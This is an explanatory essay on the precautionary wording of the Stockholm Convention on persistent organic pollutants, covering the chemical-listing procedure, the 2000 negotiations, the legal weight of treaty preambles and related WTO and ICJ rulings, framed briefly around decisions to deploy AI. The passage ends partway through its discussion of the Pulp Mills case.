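# The Stockholm Convention's precaution clause and decisions to deploy AI

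## What is the Stockholm Convention, and what does precaution mean?

Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants in 2001 to ban or restrict a class of toxic, long-lived chemicals. The treaty is a well-known example of precaution in binding law. Precaution means acting, or allowing action, against a possible serious harm before scientists have settled whether the harm will occur.

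AI developers and governments face a similar decision when a new model is ready. Deployment (making the system available for use, inside a company or to the public) may cause harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. The Convention's precautionary wording does not constrain that decision, because the Convention binds only the states that have joined it, and only on chemicals.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI on precautionary grounds, because experts cannot rule out that it will cause human extinction. The Stockholm Convention is worth studying even where it does not apply, because its members have worked under precautionary wording for more than two decades. They have had to decide, chemical by chemical, how much evidence is enough, and their decisions are evidence of how such wording works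 in practice.

### A treaty about chemicals

A persistent organic pollutant (POP) is a toxic carbon-based chemical that lasts in the environment, builds up in living things and travels far from where it was released. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), for example, are a family of related industrial chemicals that the treaty treats as one entry. Manufacturers once valued them as insulating fluids for electrical equipment because they resist heat and hardly break down, but that stability makes them a problem once they leak. PCBs collect in the fat of animals, and their concentration rises with each step up the food chain. Air, water and migratory species carry them to places where they were never made. The treaty's opening statements single out the Arctic and its indigenous communities, whose traditional foods carry the contamination (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention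 on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2001, an unofficial copy of the text).

A ban on making such a chemical does not remove what has already been made. In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service that covers United Nations environmental talks, judged that two PCB goals seemed out of reach: ending their use in equipment by 2025, and managing contaminated equipment safely by 2028. It also reported that global concentrations of many POPs are falling or holding steady.

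Negotiations began in 1997 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Delegates adopted the text in Stockholm on 22 May 2001, and it entered into force on 17 May 2004, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. The status list in the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* shows 186 Parties. A Party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that has agreed to be bound by the convention. The United States signed the convention on 23 May 2001 but has never ratified it, so it is not a Party.

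The treaty started with 12 chemicals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) sorts them into eight pesticides (including DDT), two industrial chemicals, and two groups of unwanted by-products (dioxins and furans). Each is in one or more of three annexes, and adding a chemical to an annex is called listing. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and reduce unintentional releases of those in Annex C. DDT is in Annex B because some countries still spray it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

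Two bodies handle new listings. The Review Committee consists of 31 experts whom governments nominate from the five United Nations regions. It examines each proposed chemical in three stages:

- It checks the proposal against the screening criteria in Annex D, which cover persistence, build-up in living things, long-range transport and adverse effects.
- It writes a risk profile, an assessment of whether the chemical is likely to cause significant harm far from its source.
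- It weighs the social and economic effects of possible controls, and then recommends a listing or declines to.

So the Committee decides whether a chemical warrants global action before considering what the controls would cost. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all Parties, then decides whether to list the chemical. By October 2025 the Conference had listed all 22 chemicals the Committee had recommended, though that year it granted more exemptions than the Committee had proposed. A new listing binds most Parties automatically after a set period. Others, including Argentina, Australia and Bangladesh, have declared that an amendment to the annexes binds them only once they ratify it.

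Lawyers divide a treaty into two parts, the preamble and the operative provisions. The preamble gives the reasons and aims of the agreement. In the Stockholm Convention it has twenty statements that open with words such as "Recognizing" and "Mindful", and one of them acknowledges that precaution is "embedded" in the Convention. The operative provisions follow the words "Have agreed as follows". They are the numbered articles and annexes, which contain the rules on what someone must, may or may not do. Article 3, for instance, begins "Each Party shall" and requires Parties to end production and use of Annex A chemicals. The preamble also stresses that manufacturers should take responsibility for the harm their products do and inform the public of the hazards. The duties in Article 3, however, fall on Parties and apply to manufacturers only through the laws that a Party passes.

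### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The Convention takes its idea of precaution from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed the declaration's 27 principles at a summit in Rio de Janeiro, but it is not a treaty. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a state may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

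Each part of that sentence leaves room for argument. The threatened damage must be serious or irreversible. Damage from PCBs in the Arctic food chain is both, while a passing skin rash caused by a solvent would not qualify. "Threat" presumably means more than a bare possibility, since otherwise the condition would exclude nothing, but Principle 15 sets no minimum amount of evidence.

The part about uncertainty is also worded like a condition, but read literally, it always holds. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, a comparison of American and European risk regulation, observes that full scientific certainty never exists. The phrase's effect is to stop governments from arguing that they must wait for the science to be complete.

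Economists usually call a measure cost-effective when nothing cheaper would give the same protection, so the phrase "cost-effective measures" leaves open how much protection is worth paying for. Governments have argued over the term. European and North American ministers endorsed an almost identical sentence without "cost-effective" in Bergen, Norway, in 1990. During the drafting of the 1992 climate change treaty, Wiener recounts, the United States first resisted the precaution clause and then got "cost-effective" added to it.

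Two phrases also soften Principle 15. States are to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", and the text calls precaution an "approach". American negotiators have generally opposed the word "principle" in such documents because a legal principle can be a source of law that courts enforce.

A government can therefore postpone a measure and still respect Principle 15, as long as its reason is something other than incomplete science, such as that the measure costs too much or the damage would be slight. Wiener calls this version of precaution "unobjectionable but not very helpful", because it doesn't settle what to do given the risks and the costs. His criticism is fair, since Principle 15 rules out a bad argument for delay but officials still have to choose the measure on other grounds.

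### Three strengths of precaution

People use "precaution" for rules of very different strength. Wiener cites a catalogue of 19 interpretations, but three levels of strength are enough for most purposes. To tell them apart, suppose a company wants to sell a new industrial fluid that resembles PCBs. Laboratory tests suggest that the fluid persists in soil and water, and nobody has run long-term health studies.

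In its weakest form, which is the form in Principle 15, precaution means that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The regulator may not shelve a cheap and sensible restriction merely because the health studies are missing, but it may shelve it for other reasons.

A somewhat stronger rule is that uncertainty permits action. This matters when a restriction is challenged, such as by the manufacturer in court or by an exporting country in a trade dispute. If the law grants this permission, the regulator can restrict the fluid now, and the company does not win simply by pointing to the missing studies. Not every legal system grants it in every field. Wiener contrasts two American rulings. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol, a federal appeals court upheld precautionary regulation under the Clean Air Act. Four years later, in a case about benzene in workplaces, the Supreme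 Court held that the workplace safety agency must demonstrate a "significant risk" before it regulates. The main limit of this version is that a regulator with permission remains free to do nothing. "Permission" is also hard to distinguish from "no excuse" in practice, and Wiener himself reads the Bergen sentence as a permission to regulate early.

In its strongest form, precaution requires action or shifts the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to address the threat from AI because scientific uncertainty cannot justify inaction. Principle 15 alone does not establish that duty, since a state that cannot cite uncertainty might still cite cost, or doubt that any available measure would work. To support the duty, Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the size of the possible harm and the human right to life.

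The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is lacking, so it can decide a case by itself. If nobody has shown whether the new fluid is harmful or safe, it goes on sale when the regulator carries the burden and stays off the market when the company does. American law has long put the burden on the producers of new medicines by requiring a safety review before they reach the market. The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, would extend this treatment to any activity, process or chemical, requiring the proponent to satisfy both the public and the regulators that it is safe.

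The weight of the burden depends on what the company has to prove. Wiener distinguishes proof of acceptable risk from proof of no harm at all, and argues that requiring proof of no harm would amount to a ban, because no activity could pass. Medicine would fail, and so would precautionary regulation itself, since a restriction can create new risks while it reduces the old one. A proposal to "shift the burden of proof" is therefore incomplete unless it states the standard that the evidence must meet.

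Evidence from around 2000 suggests that a stronger official rule on precaution does not necessarily make a government's regulators more cautious. The European Union's treaties base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle, while the United States has no general rule of the kind. Yet Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found that neither was more precautionary across the board, and that the differences depended more on the particular risk than on the regulatory system. Europe was stricter on hormones in beef and genetically modified food, while the United States was stricter on fine particles in the air and the risk of mad cow disease in donated blood.

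### False alarms and missed harms

Any regulator who acts on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong, either by restricting something that turns out to be harmless (a false alarm) or by permitting something that turns out to be harmful (a missed harm). For a given amount of evidence, a rule that produces fewer missed harms will usually produce more false alarms, so the case for strong precaution depends on how common each error is and how serious its consequences are.

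Critics of precaution expect it to produce many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner looked for them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that writers had cited as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if a public authority had imposed measures and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

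Only four of the 88 cases passed: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions prompted by fears about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the 88, the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that never led to regulation, or cases in which reducing one risk had raised another. The four mistakes cost mainly money, although the swine flu measures also led to some deaths.

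Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. Their study is good evidence against the critics' lists, but weaker evidence about how often each error happens. Their definition of a false alarm excludes unresolved cases and heavy-handed restrictions on real but small risks, so their count of four is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The missed harms come largely from the agency's case studies, which its editors chose because early warnings had been ignored. False alarms may also go unnoticed, because few people have a reason to keep testing a product once it is gone, whereas missed harms eventually produce sick people or dead wildlife.

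The two errors also differ in how easily a government can undo them. It can lift a mistaken ban, and the loss is then the benefit the product would have provided in the meantime. Allowing a harmful product can be harder to undo. Parties are still trying to remove PCBs from old equipment more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. This asymmetry is the best reason for treating irreversible damage separately, as Principle 15 does. It matters less when the harm is serious but reversible, because a false alarm may do just as much damage.

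## Where does precaution appear in the Convention, and what does each passage require?

The word "precaution" or "precautionary" appears in four places in the Convention: the preamble, Article 1, the last paragraph of Article 8, and Annex C. Bo Wahlström, then a scientific adviser in the chemicals office of the United Nations Environment Programme, listed them in a talk printed in Geneva Environment Network's *Precaution from Rio to Johannesburg* (2002). A fifth passage, earlier in Article 8, expresses a similar idea without using the word, borrowing the phrase about scientific certainty from Principle 15. Only the two passages in Article 8 contain a firm requirement, and both concern the procedure for listing a chemical.

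### The five passages

In the preamble, the Parties acknowledge that precaution "underlies the concerns of all the Parties" and is embedded in the Convention. This passage describes the Convention and does not require anyone to do anything. At most, it helps readers interpret an unclear article.

Article 1 states the treaty's objective, which is to protect human health and the environment from POPs, and opens with the words "Mindful of the precautionary approach as set forth in Principle 15". It is an operative provision, but it contains no "shall" and prescribes no conduct, so a state could hardly breach this article alone. It affects how people read the other articles. Its reference to Principle 15 also brings in that principle's conditions, including serious or irreversible damage and cost-effective measures.

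Article 8(7)(a) is the first passage that imposes a requirement, and it applies to the Review Committee. If the Committee concludes from its risk profile that the chemical is likely to do significant harm, the proposal "shall proceed". The next sentence reads: "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding" (text from InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties). This is the "uncertainty is no excuse" form of precaution, but it is stronger than the Rio Declaration's version because it binds a particular body at a particular step. The Committee has not yet considered costs at this step, so it cannot stop the proposal because the controls would be too expensive.

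That sentence applies once the Committee has found that harm is likely, so it does not let the Committee skip that finding. It means that members who think harm is likely, but are not certain, have sufficient grounds to proceed.

Article 8(9) requires the Conference of the Parties to "decide, in a precautionary manner, whether to list the chemical". The word "whether" allows the Conference to decide either way. The Convention does not define a precautionary manner. But the Conference must also take due account of the Committee's recommendations, "including any scientific uncertainty", so the precautionary requirement presumably rules out rejecting a chemical merely because some uncertainty remains. It is much less clear whether a government that votes against listing because of the cost has broken the rule.

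The same sentence also requires the Conference to "specify its related control measures", which include the choice of annex and any specific exemptions (time-limited permissions to keep making or using the chemical for a named purpose). Grammatically, "in a precautionary manner" modifies the decision whether to list the chemical. It is unclear whether the phrase also governs how generous the exemptions may be.

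The passage in Annex C concerns dioxins and other unintentionally produced chemicals. Under Article 5, each Party must require the best available techniques for new plants in the main source categories, such as waste incinerators, within four years of joining. Part V of the annex gives guidance on choosing these techniques. Officials "should" consider factors such as the size of the releases and the age of the plant, while bearing in mind costs and benefits and "consideration of precaution and prevention". The duty to require the best available techniques is binding, but precaution is one of several considerations in choosing them.

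### How a chemical gets listed

Only a Party can start the process. It sends a proposal to the Convention's Secretariat, which checks that the proposal contains the required information and passes it to the Committee.

The Committee then applies the screening criteria in Annex D. The copy of the treaty from the Centre for International Law gives these tests:

| Criterion | Numerical test | Evidence that can stand in for the number |
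|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or in sediment | Other evidence that the chemical is persistent enough to justify consideration |
| Build-up in living things | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor over 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, a log Kow over 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high toxicity or high build-up in other species; or monitoring data from living things |
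| Long-range transport | Half-life in air over two days, for a chemical that moves significantly through the air and whose case rests on its properties or on models | Worrying levels measured far from the source, or monitoring data showing that transport may have occurred |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate a potential for damage |

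A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to break down. If a chemical's half-life in water is exactly two months, about 1.6% of a spill is left after a year. If its half-life in soil is six months, a quarter is left after a year. The two-day figure for air is much shorter because wind moves quickly. At 20 kilometres an hour, air travels almost 1,000 kilometres in two days.

A bioconcentration factor of 5,000 means that a chemical is 5,000 times as concentrated in an animal, such as a fish, as in the water around it. The bioaccumulation factor is the same ratio but includes what the animal takes in with its food. Measuring either requires tests on animals or samples from the wild, so Annex D allows a simpler substitute. Chemists shake the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like body fat, and measure its concentration in each. Kow is the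 ratio of the concentration in octanol to that in water, and its logarithm is 5 when that ratio is 100,000.

None of these numbers is a strict cut-off. The Committee must apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", and every numerical test has an alternative. High toxicity, for example, can stand in for a high bioconcentration factor. The industrial fluid resembling PCBs from the earlier example would pass on persistence if its half-life were 50 days in water and eight months in soil, because one slow medium is enough. If nobody had tested it on fish but its log Kow were 5.8, it would pass on build-up too.

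The numbers still matter, because a proposal that meets them is hard to dispute, and governments bargained over them. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–9 December 2000* (2000), India wanted a half-life of six months in water. Canada, speaking for several Western governments, proposed two months, and the other delegations accepted. Under India's figure, a chemical with a half-life between two and six months in water that breaks down faster in soil and sediment would have needed other evidence of persistence.

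If the proposal passes screening, the Committee writes the risk profile. Annex E calls for information on production, uses, releases, hazards, monitoring and exposure, but only "as far as possible", so a gap in the data does not block the profile. Annex E is stricter about bioaccumulation. It requires a bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor based on measured values, unless the Committee judges that monitoring data meet the need. A log Kow can therefore be enough for screening, but for the risk profile someone will have to test the fluid on fish or find it in wildlife.

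Once the profile is complete, the Committee decides whether the chemical's spread over long distances is "likely" to cause "significant" harm to health or the environment, "such that global action is warranted". If so, it proceeds to a risk management evaluation under Annex F, which compares possible controls by effectiveness and cost, including environmental and health costs. The evaluation also covers whether alternatives exist, work and can be obtained, and the consequences for farming, public health and waste disposal.

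The Committee can also set a proposal aside, either at screening or after the risk profile, and in both cases the proposing side can fight on:

- After a rejection at screening, any Party may resubmit the proposal. If the Committee rejects it again, the Party may take the matter to the Conference, which can order the proposal to proceed.
- After a rejection on the risk profile, a Party may ask the Conference to have the Committee collect more information for up to a year and reconsider. If the Committee still says no, the Party may again appeal to the Conference.

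A Party that thinks the Committee was wrong to let a proposal through has no matching appeal under Article 8 and has to wait for the final decision. The procedure therefore provides several more reviews of a possible missed harm than of a possible false alarm, which is arguably a more concrete form of precaution than anything in the preamble.

At the end of its review, the Committee recommends whether the Conference should consider listing the chemical, and in which annex. It tries for consensus, but can adopt the recommendation by a two-thirds vote if that fails. The Conference must also try for consensus. If it fails, a listing needs a three-fourths majority of the Parties that vote for or against, so 36 Parties can block a listing if 140 vote.

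The amendment takes effect a year after the United Nations formally notifies the Parties, and a Party that cannot accept it may opt out during that year. Parties that made the declaration described earlier are bound only if they opt in. *The Precautionary Approach and the International Control of Toxic Chemicals* (VanderZwaag, 2011) calls the opt-in a "loophole" that runs against precaution. The criticism has merit, because a government can take part in a precautionary decision and then not apply it at home.

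### Does listing require proof of harm?

Under Article 8, governments can ban a chemical without certainty that it causes harm or a record of people or animals already injured, but they still need evidence. At screening, toxicity data that indicate a potential for damage are enough. The risk profile then forecasts what is likely to happen.

But the Committee needs evidence at every stage. After the risk profile, it must find that the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause significant harm, and that the problem warrants global action. A solvent that poisons the workers who handle it but never leaves the district does not qualify, however certain the harm. Precaution lowers the certainty the Committee needs for this finding, but the Committee still has to make it.

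The Convention does not specify how probable an outcome must be to count as "likely". In ordinary English the word suggests better than even odds, but a committee could reasonably accept lower odds when the possible damage is grave and lasting. Much therefore depends on how the experts use their discretion.

The Convention is clearer about missing evidence. If nobody has tested the fluid for toxicity, the proposing Party has nothing to offer under the fourth screening criterion, and the proposal will probably fail. The manufacturer never has to show that the fluid is safe, because the burden of proof stays with those who want the restriction.

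Other treaties put the burden on those who want to carry out a potentially harmful activity. VanderZwaag's example is the 1996 protocol on dumping waste at sea, which uses "reverse listing". States may consider dumping only the kinds of waste on a safe list, such as dredged material and fish waste, and officials may not approve a load whose contents are too poorly described to assess. By contrast, the Stockholm Convention's elimination and restriction duties do not apply to a chemical until the Conference lists it. VanderZwaag calls the Convention "thin" on precaution and its listing rule a "rather weak version", partly because of the amount of data a Party must provide.

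Campaigners read the same words more strongly. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, wrote its *Guide to New POPs* (2009) for delegates about to vote on nine chemicals. IPEN argued that the Convention "clearly mandates" a decision in a precautionary manner, which it took to mean giving priority to protecting health and the environment, and it urged governments to list all nine in Annex A. IPEN is right that Article 8(9) is mandatory, but the article governs how delegates decide and does not require them to choose Annex A. VanderZwaag's reading is closer to the text, though "weak" seems too harsh for the procedure as a whole, given the one-sided appeals.

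### New chemicals: Article 3(3)

The listing procedure is slow and usually deals with chemicals that companies already sell. Article 3(3) covers chemicals that are not yet in use. If a Party already runs a scheme for assessing new pesticides or industrial chemicals, it must regulate "with the aim of preventing" anyone from making or using those that have the characteristics of POPs, taking the Annex D criteria into account. This duty does not depend on a risk profile from the Committee or a vote by the Conference. Article 3(3) is the closest the Convention comes to a check before release, the stage at which an AI developer decides whether to deploy a new model.

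The duty in Article 3(3) has three limits. It binds only Parties that have a scheme for assessing new chemicals, and the preamble merely encourages other Parties to create one. It requires Parties to regulate "with the aim of preventing", so a Party that makes a serious attempt and fails has arguably complied. It also applies only to chemicals that "exhibit" POP characteristics, which means somebody must have tested for them. A Party whose scheme requires little data from manufacturers will find few such chemicals.

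The rule for chemicals already in use is weaker still. Under Article 3(4), Parties with assessment schemes must consider the Annex D criteria "where appropriate" when they assess those chemicals.

Wahlström counts both paragraphs among the provisions based on precaution, although neither contains the word. This is reasonable for Article 3(3), which requires governments to act on a chemical's properties before anyone could have been exposed to it. The omission of the word was deliberate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, during the drafting, one delegation insisted that a proposal to mention the precautionary principle here be withdrawn.

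The verb was also a compromise. The draft given to delegates listed "avoid", "prohibit", "prevent" and "regulate" in brackets. A working group settled on "prevent or regulate", which would have let a Party choose the weaker option. Developing countries then asked for "prevent" alone, and Australia objected. Colombia suggested "regulate with the aim of preventing", which became the treaty's wording. Some observers hoped this wording would help in "turning off the tap" of new POPs.

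### How precaution came to be spread across the treaty

Governments set themselves a deadline of the end of 2000 to finish the treaty and met five times between June 1998 and December 2000. They left the argument about precaution until late. By June 1999, a separate group of experts had worked out the scientific side of the listing procedure, including the review committee, the screening criteria and the risk profile. At the fourth session, in Bonn in March 2000, delegates ran out of time before they reached the preamble and the objective. Both were still open when about 525 participants from 122 countries met in Johannesburg on 4 December for the last session.

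The European Union wanted the "precautionary principle" in the preamble, the objective and the general obligations. Developing countries including Tanzania, the Philippines, Malaysia and Zambia supported a reference to the principle. Iran did too, but asked for a clear definition and an account of what applying it would cost. South Africa, which wanted to keep DDT available against malaria, supported the principle where it did not compromise public health or sound science.

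The other side was a loose group of industrialised countries outside the Union, including Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Canada and Australia preferred the word "approach", in line with the Rio Declaration. The American delegate called the treaty inherently precautionary and opposed reopening the Rio wording. According to CorpWatch's *South Africa*, a news report on the deal, the United States would accept precaution only in the preamble, where it would have little legal effect. A summary of the negotiating position by Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives a further reason: the meeting was not the place to define a principle, and decisions to add chemicals should continue to rest mainly on risk assessment.

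So the split was mostly between rich countries, as Wahlström also observed. *The Elaboration of the 'Stockholm Convention' on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Karlaganis, Marioni and colleagues, 2001), an account by members of the Swiss delegation, traces it to a disagreement about timing. In this account, the Europeans wanted scientists to evaluate the risk first, and would turn to precaution only if the data proved insufficient or inconclusive. The English-speaking countries thought precaution could enter at any stage, even the initial risk assessment, and so could end up excluding every new substance suspected of being a POP. If that is right, the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

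The sharpest dispute was over the listing article. On the Thursday, New Zealand presented a text for its group that removed both the precautionary principle and the language on acting despite a lack of scientific certainty. The European Union replied that a treaty not built around the principle would be meaningless. Australia warned that such language could be used to dismiss objective analysis and politicise decisions. Brazil, which accepted the term "approach", said governments had not always invoked precaution for legitimate reasons. In the working group the next day, one country asked to add "full" before "scientific certainty". The change narrows the rule so that a proposal can still be stopped for lack of any reasonable confidence, but not for lack of full certainty.

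Delegates grew irritable. One said that the name of the cat did not matter as long as it ate mice, and supporters of "approach" replied, "Make sure the cat is not a lion."

By Saturday evening the meeting had accepted a preamble that reaffirmed the precautionary approach of Principle 15, with the European Union recording a reservation. Early on Sunday morning Canada presented a package that both camps had worked out in private, covering four parts of the treaty at once:

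- The preamble would use the bare noun "precaution", which avoided the choice between "principle" and "approach".
- The reference to Principle 15 would move to the objective. The European Union had wanted that article to commit the Parties to eliminating POPs by applying the precautionary principle.
- The listing article would contain the sentence on scientific certainty, the "precautionary manner" and the appeals to the Conference.
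- Annex C would mention the "consideration" of precaution and prevention, where some delegations had wanted "the principles".

The meeting accepted it. Karlaganis and colleagues recall that the European Union, Norway, Switzerland and others first had to put considerable pressure on the Australian delegation.

The bargain put precaution in several places because each side cared about different ones, and it did not require the two sides to agree on what a "precautionary manner" was. The European Union got precaution into the operative articles, where it could affect which chemicals the Conference lists. Its opponents kept the word "principle" out of every reference to precaution and tied the objective to a Rio text they already accepted.

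Both sides then described the result in their own terms. In the closing session, Australia stressed that the treaty had a science-based procedure for adding chemicals and was consistent with the Rio Declaration. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003), the European Commission asked the Union's member governments to approve the Convention and called it a framework "based on the precautionary principle", a phrase that does not appear in the treaty.

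## What legal force does a treaty preamble have?

In international courts, a preamble can help settle what an unclear article means, but it almost never creates a duty by itself. The American delegates in Johannesburg therefore had good reason to want precaution confined to the preamble. When governments have relied on precaution in court, judges have let it influence how they read a treaty, but not replace the treaty's wording or shift the burden of proof.

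### How lawyers read a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out rules for interpreting treaties. Courts treat these rules as customary international law (rules that bind states because states follow them and believe they are legally required to), so they apply even to countries that never joined the Vienna Convention. Article 31(1) requires readers to give a treaty's words their "ordinary meaning", in context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose" (reproduced in Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). Under Article 31(2), the context includes the preamble and annexes.

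Suppose a Party must end the "use" of a chemical, and a company keeps old drums of it in a warehouse. In ordinary English, storing something is not using it. The context supports that reading, because Article 6 of the Stockholm Convention deals with stockpiles separately. Since Article 6 leaves no gap for the preamble to fill, the preamble's mention of preventing harm "at all stages" of a chemical's life cycle is not a reason to stretch "use" to cover storage. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention does not formally rank a treaty's preamble below its articles, but a specific rule is better evidence of what the governments agreed.

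In 1998, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which hears appeals in trade disputes, said that an interpreter starts with the words of the provision and looks to the purpose of the whole treaty when those words are "equivocal or inconclusive", or to confirm a reading. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention also lets the interpreter consult the negotiating record to confirm a meaning or to resolve one that is obscure or absurd. The record helps little with the Stockholm precaution statement because the delegates did not settle their disagreement.

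### Can a preamble bind anyone?

Mbengue (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *The Notion of Preamble*, takes the usual view that preambles help readers interpret a treaty but generally create no legal obligations. Mbengue adds a condition that matters for precaution: a preamble can guide interpretation only if its wording is precise enough. According to *Binding force and interpretative value*, published by the International Labour Organization (ILO), which oversees treaties on working conditions, the ILO's Legal Adviser has likewise consistently held that preambles do not bind, while their value for interpretation is "beyond question".

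The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, reasoned similarly in 1966, in a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule of what is now Namibia. The court held that humanitarian considerations may inspire rules of law but are not rules of law in themselves. It compared them to the preamble of the United Nations Charter, which it said provides the moral and political basis for the Charter's specific provisions.

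There are exceptions. In 1952 the same court heard a dispute between France and the United States about trade with Morocco, then under French control. The preamble of a 1906 treaty had promised "economic liberty without any inequality", and the court found that the governments had meant this principle to bind them. It reasoned that the principle was already established in Morocco before the treaty reaffirmed it. The preamble was therefore evidence of a duty that had another source.

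Mbengue suggests that parts of the Stockholm preamble may have binding content for a related reason, because they contain principles of international law. He cites the statement on precaution and another in which states accept responsibility for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. The argument is much stronger for the second statement, because states already owed each other that duty under customary law. The status of precaution was still unsettled in December 2000, when delegates were arguing over whether to call it a principle. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law, but if they are right, the duty comes from that principle and the preamble is at most evidence for it.

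A preamble can also apply to matters its treaty does not regulate. The governments that signed the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare declared in its preamble that the principles of international law still protected people in cases the treaty's rules did not cover. Someone worried about a technology that no treaty covers could not rely on the Stockholm preamble in the same way, because the Parties described precaution as embedded "within this Convention" and did not extend it to anything outside.

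Some scholars think that lawyers and politicians underrate preambles. Hulme's *Preambles in Treaty Interpretation* (2016) starts from the American debate over New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in which experienced foreign-policy figures took opposite and extreme positions on whether its preamble mattered. Hulme argues that neither position fits the Vienna Convention or the decisions of international tribunals, and that there is "no basis" for dismissing preambles as legally inconsequential by nature. This is compatible with the usual view, because both sides accept that preambles affect interpretation and disagree about how much.

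### US–Shrimp: a preamble that helped

The best-known example of a preamble influencing a decision is the 1998 trade dispute over shrimp and sea turtles. Shrimp nets drown turtles, so the United States required its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let trapped turtles escape, and banned shrimp from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO, as Musto and Redgwell recount.

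Trade rules normally prohibit such a ban. The United States relied on an exception in Article XX(g) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade for measures that conserve "exhaustible natural resources". India, Pakistan and Thailand replied that the phrase meant finite stocks such as minerals and excluded animals, which reproduce. They also pointed out that delegates drafting the exception in the 1940s had discussed manganese.

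The WTO Appellate Body rejected this reading. It reasoned that nothing in the phrase "exhaustible natural resource" limits it to minerals, and that a species that reproduces can still die out. It then turned to the preamble of the 1994 agreement that created the WTO. The older trade agreement had aimed at "full use of the resources of the world", which governments replaced with optimal use in line with sustainable development. The Appellate Body concluded that the new wording must add "colour, texture and shading" to its reading of the trade agreements, and that sea turtles were an exhaustible natural resource.

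The preamble probably mattered less than that phrase suggests. The Appellate Body also cited the treaties on the law of the sea and on biological diversity, an international list of endangered species, and two earlier trade rulings that had counted fish as exhaustible. The Appellate Body might well have reached the same result without the preamble, which added evidence that WTO members had accepted environmental protection as a legitimate aim.

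The United States still lost, because the opening words of Article XX bar a country from applying an exception in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably. American officials had given fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adopt the devices, but gave the complainants four months. They also refused shrimp caught with the right devices if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body considered the preamble here too, but a shared environmental goal could not excuse unequal treatment. The United States later changed how it applied the law, and in October 2001 the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's renewed attempt to overturn the ban (Pruzin, 2001).

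The panel that first heard the case had decided against the United States because bans of this kind could undermine the multilateral trading system. In a less noticed part of the 1998 ruling, the Appellate Body reversed that finding. It held that maintaining the system is a premise of the WTO agreement, but not an obligation or a rule for judging a particular measure. A treaty's broad purpose therefore does not replace its text, whichever side the purpose favours.

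### EC–Hormones: precaution without a textual directive

Earlier in 1998, the same tribunal dealt with precaution directly. The European Communities, now part of the European Union, had banned meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. The outcome depended on the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement), which requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment under Article 5.1.

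The Europeans argued that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law, and that under it a government could act before all scientists agreed on the "possibility and magnitude" of a risk. The WTO Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had that status, and looked at how far the SPS Agreement itself provided for it. It found precaution reflected in three places:

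- The sixth paragraph of the preamble recognises each member's right to choose its own level of health protection.
- Article 3.3 lets a member choose a level higher than international standards imply.
- Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

The Appellate Body also told trade panels to bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence when damage to human health may be irreversible. But it held that, without "a clear textual directive", a panel must apply the normal rules of interpretation. Precaution did not override the requirement of a risk assessment, and the ban failed because it did not rest on a proper one.

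The Europeans expressly chose not to invoke Article 5.7, an operative article written for cases of scientific uncertainty. They relied instead on the general principle, which was not enough to displace a specific requirement.

The ruling weakens the case that the Stockholm Convention's preamble has legal force, but somewhat strengthens the case for Article 8, whose sentence on scientific certainty is arguably the kind of clear directive the Appellate Body had in mind.

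### Pulp Mills: precaution and the burden of proof

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, one of which, the Orion mill, began operating. Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty on the use of the river. It argued that the treaty's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, so Uruguay had to show that the mill was safe, or at least that both sides shared the burden equally.

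In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that precaution "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the treaty in dispute, but that this does not mean it reverses the burden of proof. Whoever asserts a fact has to establish it, though the court expected the defending state to co-operate by providing evidence it holds.

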